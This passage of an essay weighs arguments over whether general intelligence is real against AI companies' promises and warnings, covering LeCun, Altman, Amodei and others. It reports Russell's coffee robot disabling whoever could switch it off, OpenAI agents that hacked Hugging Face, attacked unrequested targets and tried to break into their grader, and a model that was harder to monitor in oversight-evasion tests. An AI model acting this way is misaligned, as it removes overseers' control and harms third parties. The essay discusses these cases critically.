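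An SAI might even avoid the limit that Chollet relies on. His formula counts the experience a learner needs, while SAI's official measure is speed, which a company can often buy with more computers. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go in little time but very inefficiently by Chollet's measure. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency under realistic resource limits in their closing discussion, so they may have meant something closer to Chollet's idea.

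### Do specialists beat generalists?

Goldfeder and colleagues think one AI system should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. Their best example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed and trained for proteins alone. They doubt that a system that also folded laundry would match AlphaFold, unless part of the system specialised in proteins.

One argument for this is that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among ever more tasks, the share for each shrinks towards zero. This would settle the question if each task needed its own share, but learning to read helps a student with both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can help each other. Other tasks interfere with each other, which machine-learning researchers call negative transfer. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, and if two tasks need the same number changed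 in opposite directions, improving the model at one makes it worse at the other.

Some large models reduce the problem by sending each input to only some of their internal parts. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation too. The parts are specialised, but the whole model is still general, just as a hospital with heart and eye departments is still a general hospital to its patients. If such a model counts as a specialist, then the claim that specialists win doesn't rule out anything AI companies are trying to build.

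OpenAI has run a more direct test using a programming contest. In 2024 it entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Its engineers had tuned the system for the contest and designed strategies by hand for choosing which answers to submit. The system finished in the 49th percentile under the normal rules, and reached a gold-medal score only when OpenAI relaxed them. OpenAI later tried o3, a newer general-purpose model, on the same problems, and it reached a gold-medal score under the normal rules without the handmade strategies.

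General models did even better the next year. OpenAI didn't train a special model for the 2025 olympiad, but its system still finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. Its main model had just reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That September, OpenAI entered general-purpose models in the world finals of the main programming contest for university students. According to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), the models solved all twelve problems, eleven of them on the first attempt, while the best human team solved eleven.

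These results don't show that a generalist beats a specialist with the same resources, because o3 was a more advanced model than the one behind o1-ioi. Specialised methods also still helped. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, took a general model that anyone can download and had it write many programs for each problem. They grouped programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted answers from each in turn. With this method, the model reached gold on the 2025 problems.

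*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a more specialised system. Its developers trained a general language model on programming problems and then adapted it to the 2026 olympiad. In a live evaluation during the contest, the system beat the highest human score.

Goldfeder and colleagues agree with the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. But they think a system can still gain from concentrating on one subject, even if its designers know little about it. Their distinction between relying on human knowledge and concentrating on one subject fits this record quite well. OpenAI's handmade strategies for 2024 contained a lot of human knowledge, and a stronger model made them unnecessary, while the 2026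 system gained from concentration.

The record doesn't show that we must choose between general and specialised systems. The winning specialised system of 2026 began as a general model, so most of its training was already useful for other tasks. General models have also had successes well outside contests this year, including GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the Navier–Stokes proof. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead development of Google's Gemini models, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He adds that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

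Anyone who can turn a general model into a specialist at a modest cost gets most of the benefits of both, whether they are a company or someone who wants a model that specializes in breaking into computers.

### Why LeCun isn't worried

LeCun dismisses the danger mainly because of his views on what machines will want and how carefully people will build them. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". The article led to a long online argument, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

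The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that a machine doesn't need such a drive. He imagined a robot that feels no hatred, has no survival instinct, and gets its only reward from fetching coffee. Somebody nearby may switch it off first, and the robot has a button that would disable that person. If the coffee is worth one point and the chance of being switched off is 1%, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 points on average and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses it.

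LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. In this example, a penalty of half a point for disabling anyone would be enough, because pressing the button would then be worth only 0.5. LeCun's robot is safe because its designers remembered the penalty that the designers of Russell's robot forgot, but designers can't write a penalty for a harm that nobody thought of. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

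LeCun and Russell also disagreed about what Facebook's experience showed. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier, and took this as an example of people correcting an objective when problems appear. Russell took it as proof that clever people do put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of users. Both are right about Facebook, but a company can correct a mistake only if it is still able to afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell might not.

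None of this depends on whether intelligence is general, and only the last of LeCun's five numbered points comes close to depending on it. He argued that a second machine, built solely to neutralise a rogue superintelligence, would win every time if it had similar computing power, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". He had made the same suggestion in a 2016 Facebook post that he labelled as not really serious, so Muehlhauser (2016) ignored it in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* and answered the rest. LeCun gave no sign that he was joking when he repeated the suggestion in 2019.

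LeCun's argument is about how to defeat a general superintelligence, so it doesn't deny that one could exist. The contest results don't show that a specialised system would "always" win, and a guard can be specialised only if its designers know what it has to guard against. If specialists do win, that also helps attackers, since a program built only to break into power grids ought to beat a general system that has to protect a grid along with everything else. LeCun himself noted that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He meant that a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable too, but the example also shows that a threat doesn't have to be general.

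LeCun has also been calm because he thinks human-level AI is a long way off. In the 2016 post he put any risk at least a few decades away, and Muehlhauser agreed this was probably right. On the December podcast he called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". How reassuring this is depends on whether people would notice the danger in time and stop. In *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, one of LeCun's critics calls this the main disagreement, and doubts that institutions such as Meta would reliably stop if they couldn't make AI safe.

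In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He thinks such incidents are entirely preventable, and he may be right.

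This is still awkward for LeCun. Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what its designers asked. In 2019, LeCun reassured people that only the very stupid or incompetent would build a powerful machine without proper safeguards. By 2026, he was saying that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The agents didn't cause a catastrophe, but he can no longer assume that the people building the most capable systems will be careful.

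### Two voices at Meta

While LeCun worked at Meta, he spoke for the company as well as for himself. In February 2025, he told a conference in Paris that "We don't like the term AGI" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes the passage. He said Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI. A year earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had announced that the company's long-term aim was to build general intelligence.

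The two men disagreed much more about the term "AGI" than about the technology. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* quotes LeCun saying of AGI, "I hate that term," and reports that he also said human-level machines are possible and desirable. In slides from a January 2024 lecture, LeCun (2024) wrote that future AI assistants would need "(super-)human-level intelligence" and would be like a staff of smart people. He wanted to put them in smart glasses, which Meta sells.

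On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter for Meta, *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them achieve their goals, be better friends and "experience any adventure". He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He also expected "novel safety concerns", and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download.

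The second step in the argument for catastrophe is a system that improves itself toward superintelligence. LeCun could dislike the word "general" without contradicting any of this. An outsider who heard him say that there is no general intelligence, and concluded that Meta wasn't building anything of the kind, would have misunderstood both men.

Their more serious disagreement was about method. LeCun thought large language models would never reach human-level intelligence, let alone the superintelligence Zuckerberg wanted, and he said at Davos in January 2026 that this view had made him unpopular at Meta. The company followed Zuckerberg's view. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that its decision to concentrate on language models and spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres contributed to LeCun's departure. If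 LeCun is right about the method, Meta is unlikely to fulfil its promises with these models, and they are also unlikely to become a general threat.

In August 2026 Zuckerberg set out the promises in more detail in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which predicts that within a few years people will use superintelligence "beyond human capacity". It promises everyone a personal agent that works day and night, and a tutor with a PhD in every subject. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had hoped to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects this to be possible much sooner. He also lists problems to solve, including making sure that humanity keeps control of superintelligence, "so it serves rather than endangers us".

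His solution is a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, he writes, that person could probably "break into almost any technical system". If everybody had one, they would use it to repair their own systems, and the world would be safer than it is now. LeCun holds a similar view. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from his time at Meta, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than anything else.

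Zuckerberg's example is more alarming than he seems to intend, because it implies that a large enough lead in hacking alone could give its owner enormous power, without general intelligence. Sharing the ability removes the lead, but this protects people only if defenders can repair flaws as fast as attackers find them. That is plausible for software but much less so for disease, since a new vaccine, unlike a pathogen, has to go through trials. Zuckerberg's main argument about biological weapons is that people have had the means to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely used them.

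A balance between owners also doesn't protect against a fault in the machines. If billions of personal agents are copies of one Meta model, they may all make the same mistake. Zuckerberg proposes some outside checks, including government access to new models while they are still being trained. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will also be able to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them.

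### AMI Labs and the physical world

LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is named after the term he already preferred to AGI. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. The company is developing "world models", systems meant to learn, largely from video, how the world behaves and to predict what will happen if they take a particular action. LeCun wants them to predict a simplified description of a scene rather than every pixel, because most of the detail is unpredictable and doesn't matter. Similarly, someone who knocks a glass off a table can foresee that it will break without foreseeing the shape of each piece.

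At Davos, LeCun called world models "the next AI revolution". The company's investors are paying for a route to human-level intelligence and beyond, under another name.

His case against language models rests partly on an argument about errors, which Goldfeder and colleagues repeat. Such a model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each step has a chance *e* of going wrong, and no mistake can be put right, the chance that all *n* steps are correct is

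(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error, an answer of 100 steps is right about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but people who write programs or proofs often make mistakes and fix them, and models can too. In the 2026 work on programming contests, five rounds of correction raised one model's score from 304 points to 502.

LeCun's better argument is that machines learn physical skills slowly. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports on a talk in which he called language models a dead end. According to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, he told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepted that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, where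 the sequences are more predictable.

That concession leaves a good deal of both promise and danger in place, since much of AI research and much of hacking consist of programming and mathematics. LeCun's argument does postpone anything that requires a machine to act competently in the physical world, such as a household robot, an automated laboratory or an army that needs no people.

AMI Labs exists to remove this obstacle but isn't close yet. Tech Times reports that research from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the aim but found that current models are still brittle. If the company succeeds, its machines will be able to predict the results of their actions and plan how to reach a goal. LeCun would then lose one of his reasons for not worrying. He would have to rely on designers to give the machines safe objectives, the point on which he and Russell disagreed in 2019.

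## What OpenAI and other companies promise from AGI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the kind of language models that LeCun calls a dead end, and they promise more from AI than anyone discussed so far. They disagree on what they are promising. Some of their definitions treat intelligence as one quantity, and others describe a single machine that can do nearly everything. A few require only that many systems together get a lot of work done, and an argument that general intelligence doesn't exist weakens these the least.

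### OpenAI's three definitions

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI by the work it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" leaves open whether one system does all of that work. A thousand specialised programs, each better than people at one job, might meet the definition if those jobs made up most of the economy. Kevin Kelly expects something like this, though he calls superhuman AI a myth.

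OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is the phrase the critics attack. A company could meet the Charter's definition with its thousand programs and still have no system that is generally smarter than humans.

Sam Altman used a third definition in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" and used it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". His main example is a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It needs a lot of supervision and is surprisingly bad at some things. Altman asks the reader to imagine a million of these agents, and similar agents in every field of knowledge work.

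Altman expects this to make science much faster, and he can imagine a world in which "we cure all diseases". He thinks that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone on earth had in 2025. The economic part of the promise depends mainly on the number of agents, and a critic of the idea of general intelligence could accept most of it. Curing diseases this way is harder. Altman says his agent won't have the biggest new ideas, and a million junior-level agents without big ideas might not find many cures.

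### Intelligence as a logarithm

Elsewhere in the essay, Altman does treat intelligence as a single quantity. His first observation is that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", mainly computing power and data. This means that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If $100 million buys a model at level 8, $1 billion buys level 9 and $10 billion buys level 10.

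On its own, this sounds like a reason to stop spending. Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, so a customer with a fixed budget can move up roughly one level a year. His third is that the value of each further step in intelligence is "super-exponential", from which he concludes that investors have no reason to stop. Some invented figures show how much depends on this last claim:

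| Spending | Level | Value if each step triples it | Value if the steps multiply it by 10, 20 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 8 | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $1 billion | 9 | $0.6 billion | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | 10 | $1.8 billion | $40 billion |
| $100 billion | 11 | $5.4 billion | $1,600 billion |

Tripling at every step is exponential growth, but the investor still loses money from the second row onwards. Altman needs value to grow about as fast as it does in the last column, and he gives no figures to show that this happens.

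The first observation has better support. AI researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as its training resources grow. Calling a lower error "more intelligence" is a further step. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, helped to document these laws and describes them more carefully than Altman does. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that more computing power and training bring predictable gains in almost every mental skill that researchers can test. If every ability in a model's profile improves, the later model is more capable than the earlier one, and nobody has to combine the abilities into one score. Someone who denies that intelligence is a quantity can therefore reject Altman's sentence but still has to address Amodei's claim.

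The logarithm also makes a sudden intelligence explosion somewhat less likely. For each equal step, a machine that improves AI would need ten times the resources, or equivalent savings. Ray Kurzweil told Kelly something similar. But steady steps can still pass the human level. If each step is worth so much more than the last to a drug company, it might also be worth much more to someone who wants to attack a power grid. Altman doesn't explain why only the good uses would grow so quickly.

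### Welcome to the AGI era

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Journalists differed on whether the company shared his view. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, writes that OpenAI thinks Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and quotes the Charter's definition. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, writes that OpenAI isn't officially calling it AGI. A few days earlier, Altman had apparently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, but the source, Hermes (2026), *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, is a blog post that a bot seems to have written.

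If we use the Charter's definition, the claim needs evidence about work. OpenAI showed Astra laying out a circuit board, formatting a legal contract and filling in a draft tax return. Astra also scored 72.6% on part of a computer-use test, taking about 40 minutes per task. That is a much wider range of abilities for one system than Steven Pinker's talk of gadgets would suggest. But a sample of tasks doesn't establish that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, a good deal of which is physical. Fried also notes that nobody yet knew how well it would do such tasks in the real world without critical errors.

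People can agree about what Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. Kelly's pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with those early models. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the term when the field was out of fashion, tried Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. Joscha Bach, another of those researchers, wants a system that reads far less than a person and learns much better, which is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency.

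OpenAI decided that Astra was dangerous without needing to settle any of this. Astra is the first model the company has placed at its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety tests and restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

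### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of hype, so in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he writes of "powerful AI" instead. He defines it in more detail than OpenAI defines AGI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner "across most relevant fields". It could use a computer as a person does, work alone for days or weeks, and direct laboratory equipment or people. Its owner could run millions of copies, each thinking perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a human. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

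By intelligence Amodei means a general ability to solve problems. In a footnote he says that some researchers see intelligence as a collection of separate abilities and others as a general factor, and he leaves that question "for another time". He can do so because anyone can check field by field whether a system meets his definition. A system that beat the best biologists at biology and the best programmers at programming would already meet much of it. In effect he is describing Bostrom's superintelligence. He assumes that one kind of model can excel in most fields, but he allows groups of copies to specialise, much as Goldfeder and colleagues recommend.

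Amodei's main promise is that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years.

The figure comes from a rough calculation. Amodei estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, each year would bring ten years' worth. He thinks a lack of talent holds these discoveries back, because a small number of people make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.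 He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so many teams could work at once.

Amodei accepts much of what Kelly says about thinkism. He lists the speed of the outside world and the need for data among the limits on intelligence, and compares clever AI to pilots in an air force that has run out of planes. Because of these limits, he promises a tenfold speed-up but is very sceptical of a hundredfold one, which would require too many experiments to go right the first time.

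The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because we know in hindsight that this neglected idea worked but not how many similar ones would have failed. If a machine suggested all of them, someone would still have to test them. Ten times as many projects might need roughly ten times as many laboratories. Amodei could correctly reply that better scientists waste fewer experiments, but it isn't clear that this would be enough for the full tenfold increase.

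Amodei's timetable has also changed. In 2024 he counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", so he presumably thinks powerful AI is close.

### The same premise for the dangers

When Amodei wrote about the risks in January 2026, he repeated the same definition of powerful AI. He then asked what a national security adviser should think if a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared around 2027. Amodei believes that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and that a dictator who controlled it might do the same. He doesn't think AI will inevitably seek power, and calls the usual argument that it will vague and full of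 hidden assumptions. But he worries that companies can't reliably predict what training will produce. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes AI's potential for both good and harm to "the incredible power of cognition".

If the multidimensionality argument showed that no such country of geniuses could exist, it would rule out the cures and the AI takeover that Amodei describes, but not the danger he considers nearest. In the September essay, he discusses the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a swarm would have to be very good at hacking and at working together, but it wouldn't have to know any biology, so it would need much less general ability than the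 benefits he describes would require.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has the most demanding definition of AGI. Kahn quotes him at Davos in January 2026 defining it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. By his definition, an AI would have to come up with important conjectures of its own as well as solve hard equations. Hassabis thought current systems were "nowhere near" this. He gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade and expected it to need one or two more breakthroughs, for example in learning continuously or from a few examples. Amodei, who appeared with him, expected AI to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years.

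Hassabis's definition requires one system that matches people in every ability. It doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, because each ability can be compared separately. A good argument that every machine must have gaps in its abilities would therefore be a bigger problem for him than for Altman. Hassabis has said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. Some of what he hopes for might be possible without AGI. AlphaFold, for example, has been very useful to biologists even though it can't write a sentence.

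All three men also warn about what they are building. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the leaders of other large AI companies joined him, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Their usual reason for continuing to build the technology is that somebody less careful would build it otherwise. That reason may be self-serving, but they consistently affirm general intelligence, whether they are talking about danger or cures.

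### Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen

Some others in the industry promise the benefits of AGI and dismiss the risk of catastrophe. *The AGI Inquisition* (Monroe, 2026), a blog post hostile to the whole industry, lists Jensen Huang among those who announced that Astra had begun the age of AGI. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. He had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI was here. Fridman had defined it as an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang pointed out that the company wouldn't have to last, and said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building another Nvidia.

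In January 2026, on the No Priors podcast, Huang had said that no researcher was anywhere near creating a "god AI", which would understand human language, genomes, molecules and physics all supremely well. He also complained that stories about the end of the world discourage the investment that would make AI safer.

Huang therefore accepts a modest kind of general intelligence. He denies that a god AI, a machine supreme in every subject, is coming soon, which is a forecast about how fast AI will improve. That forecast is reassuring only if less capable AI isn't dangerous. Astra is far less capable than a god AI, and OpenAI still kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities from the public. His point about investment is fair, but the same money also makes AI more capable.

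Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He begins with general intelligence, arguing that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, from work to health, and that AI will make this advantage available to everybody. The intelligence he describes is the same general factor, *g*, that Pinker calls irrelevant to AI. Andreessen predicts that every child will have an endlessly patient tutor, every scientist will have an expert assistant, and the economy will grow much faster.

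Andreessen rejects the danger for a different reason. He argues that machines have no motives, and that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. Because evolution never gave it a will to survive, he calls the fear that it will decide to kill us a "category error" and thinks it no more likely to come alive than a toaster. LeCun and Pinker make a similar argument about the drive to dominate. Andreessen can at least make this argument without undermining his promises of AI tutors and assistants.

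It has aged badly, however. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Even if LeCun is right that they were only following instructions, they did so in a way nobody wanted, and they didn't need to be alive to do it. Companies train agents to keep pursuing goals through long tasks because customers will pay for that. Much of the economic growth Andreessen expects would presumably come from such agents, and his comparison of AI to a toaster fits them worse than it fits a chatbot.

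Neither man is like the investor who calls general intelligence a myth while buying shares in companies that promise to build it. Neither supports the claim that intelligence is many things and that AI is therefore harmless.

### Warnings as advertising

A common objection is that companies warn about AI because the warnings help sell it. Saying that a product might take over the world implies that it is very powerful, and rules against dangerous models could be expensive enough to keep out smaller rivals. Monroe remarks that the boosters and the doomers are often the same people. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 essay also "reads as a positioning statement". Andreessen compared the heads of AI companies who ask for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, rather than the Baptists who sincerely supported it.

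Amodei acknowledges that people accuse him of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture the regulators. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha defends him and thinks Amodei feels a real obligation to describe what he sees coming. Amodei was working on AI safety by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. In early 2015, several months before OpenAI launched, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. They may have since found that the warnings are good for business, but they didn't invent them for that purpose.

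The stronger reply is that a company proves its sincerity by making sacrifices. In *Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main new example, which is that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable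 to alignment and related projects.

A delay like this is good evidence that a company means its warnings only if an insincere company would have avoided it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a public deception. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but it counts somewhat against the claim that Anthropic made a sacrifice.

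Amodei's strategy makes it difficult for an outsider to separate conviction from good marketing. He wants a "race to the top", in which responsible companies attract the best staff and rivals copy them to keep up. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he encourages them to tell the companies they turned down why. If he is right that caution helps a company recruit, then caution is partly advertising, and the company sacrifices less by it than it seems to. This may be very good for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

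Other critics say that these measures do too little. Anthropic has promised not to use each new leading model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days after training it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model and finds that this rule would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers would continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" forecast, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Its response to Amodei's essay, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause as soon as possible. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the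 14-day offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

These critics think Amodei underestimates the danger or what it would take to deal with it. A six-week delay could lose Anthropic a good part of its lead, and so be decent evidence that he means what he says, yet make almost no difference to anyone's safety.

Suspicion about motives also applies to people who say there is nothing to fear. Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down, and Andreessen's firm owns shares in companies that regulation might hold back. This suspicion applies most directly to the promises, since promising a cure for cancer advertises AI better than warning about botnets. Someone who ignores Amodei's fears because he has something to sell should be at least as doubtful about the promise of 150-year lifespans.

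## Critics who turn the argument against the promises

Some critics distrust the promised cures as much as the predicted catastrophe. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender describe two futures that believers in AGI imagine. In one, a machine with the right values brings limitless abundance, and in the other, a superintelligence wipes everyone out. Hanna and Bender think the two visions come from the same mistake, and find them mystical because both depend on a "robot god".

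### A word that suits its sellers

These critics mainly complain that nobody can say exactly what AGI is, which benefits the people raising money for it. OpenAI's Charter defines it by valuable work, and Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no short definition. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it by the ability to generate $100 billion in profit. A company that promises AGI can later pick a definition its product meets, whereas if it promised to cure one disease by 2030, everyone could see whether it failed.

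The promise of AGI already affects people's decisions. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said we shouldn't worry about the emissions from AI because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also blame promises of AGI for helping to motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It replies to Schmidt that climate change is largely a problem of political will and international cooperation, which AGI wouldn't supply. It adds that people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how those fixes would work. It also points to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars pursuing general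 advances in AI and got very little. In its view, warnings of extinction, like the promises, make AI look all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

This argument is a good reason not to pay for AGI when nobody can explain how it would do what its sellers promise, but it is a poor way to judge what the machines can do. A machine can cause harm even if the term "AGI" is vague.

Both texts also make claims about what AI can do that we can now check. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words from other words, and mock the idea that such a program could do science on its own. The AI Now Institute endorses the view that large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already created. It dismisses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a narrow, closed-ended test and a poor proxy for the ability to cure cancer.

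The Navier–Stokes problem had no known answer until an OpenAI model solved it in 2026. If this is only predicting words or remixing, as a sceptic can still call it, then predicting words is enough to produce original mathematics. The critics' other examples have held up better. AI hasn't cured cancer, and it hasn't ended homelessness in California, which the state's governor had suggested it could help to do. Hanna and Bender also attack Demis Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years for eliminating disease, but that period has hardly begun.

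The AI Now Institute also cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They may have been right in a narrow sense. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that the figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. A researcher could therefore have been right that larger models of the old kind would disappoint and still have been surprised by how far AI had progressed by 2026.

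### AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen colleagues (2025) argue to their fellow researchers that AGI is a bad goal for the field even if someone could reach it. They describe six traps that this goal makes worse.

Two of the traps arise because the term "AGI" is vague. Laboratories that all say they are pursuing AGI seem to agree, but they may want quite different things. If nobody has said what would count as failure, researchers can present almost any good result as progress.

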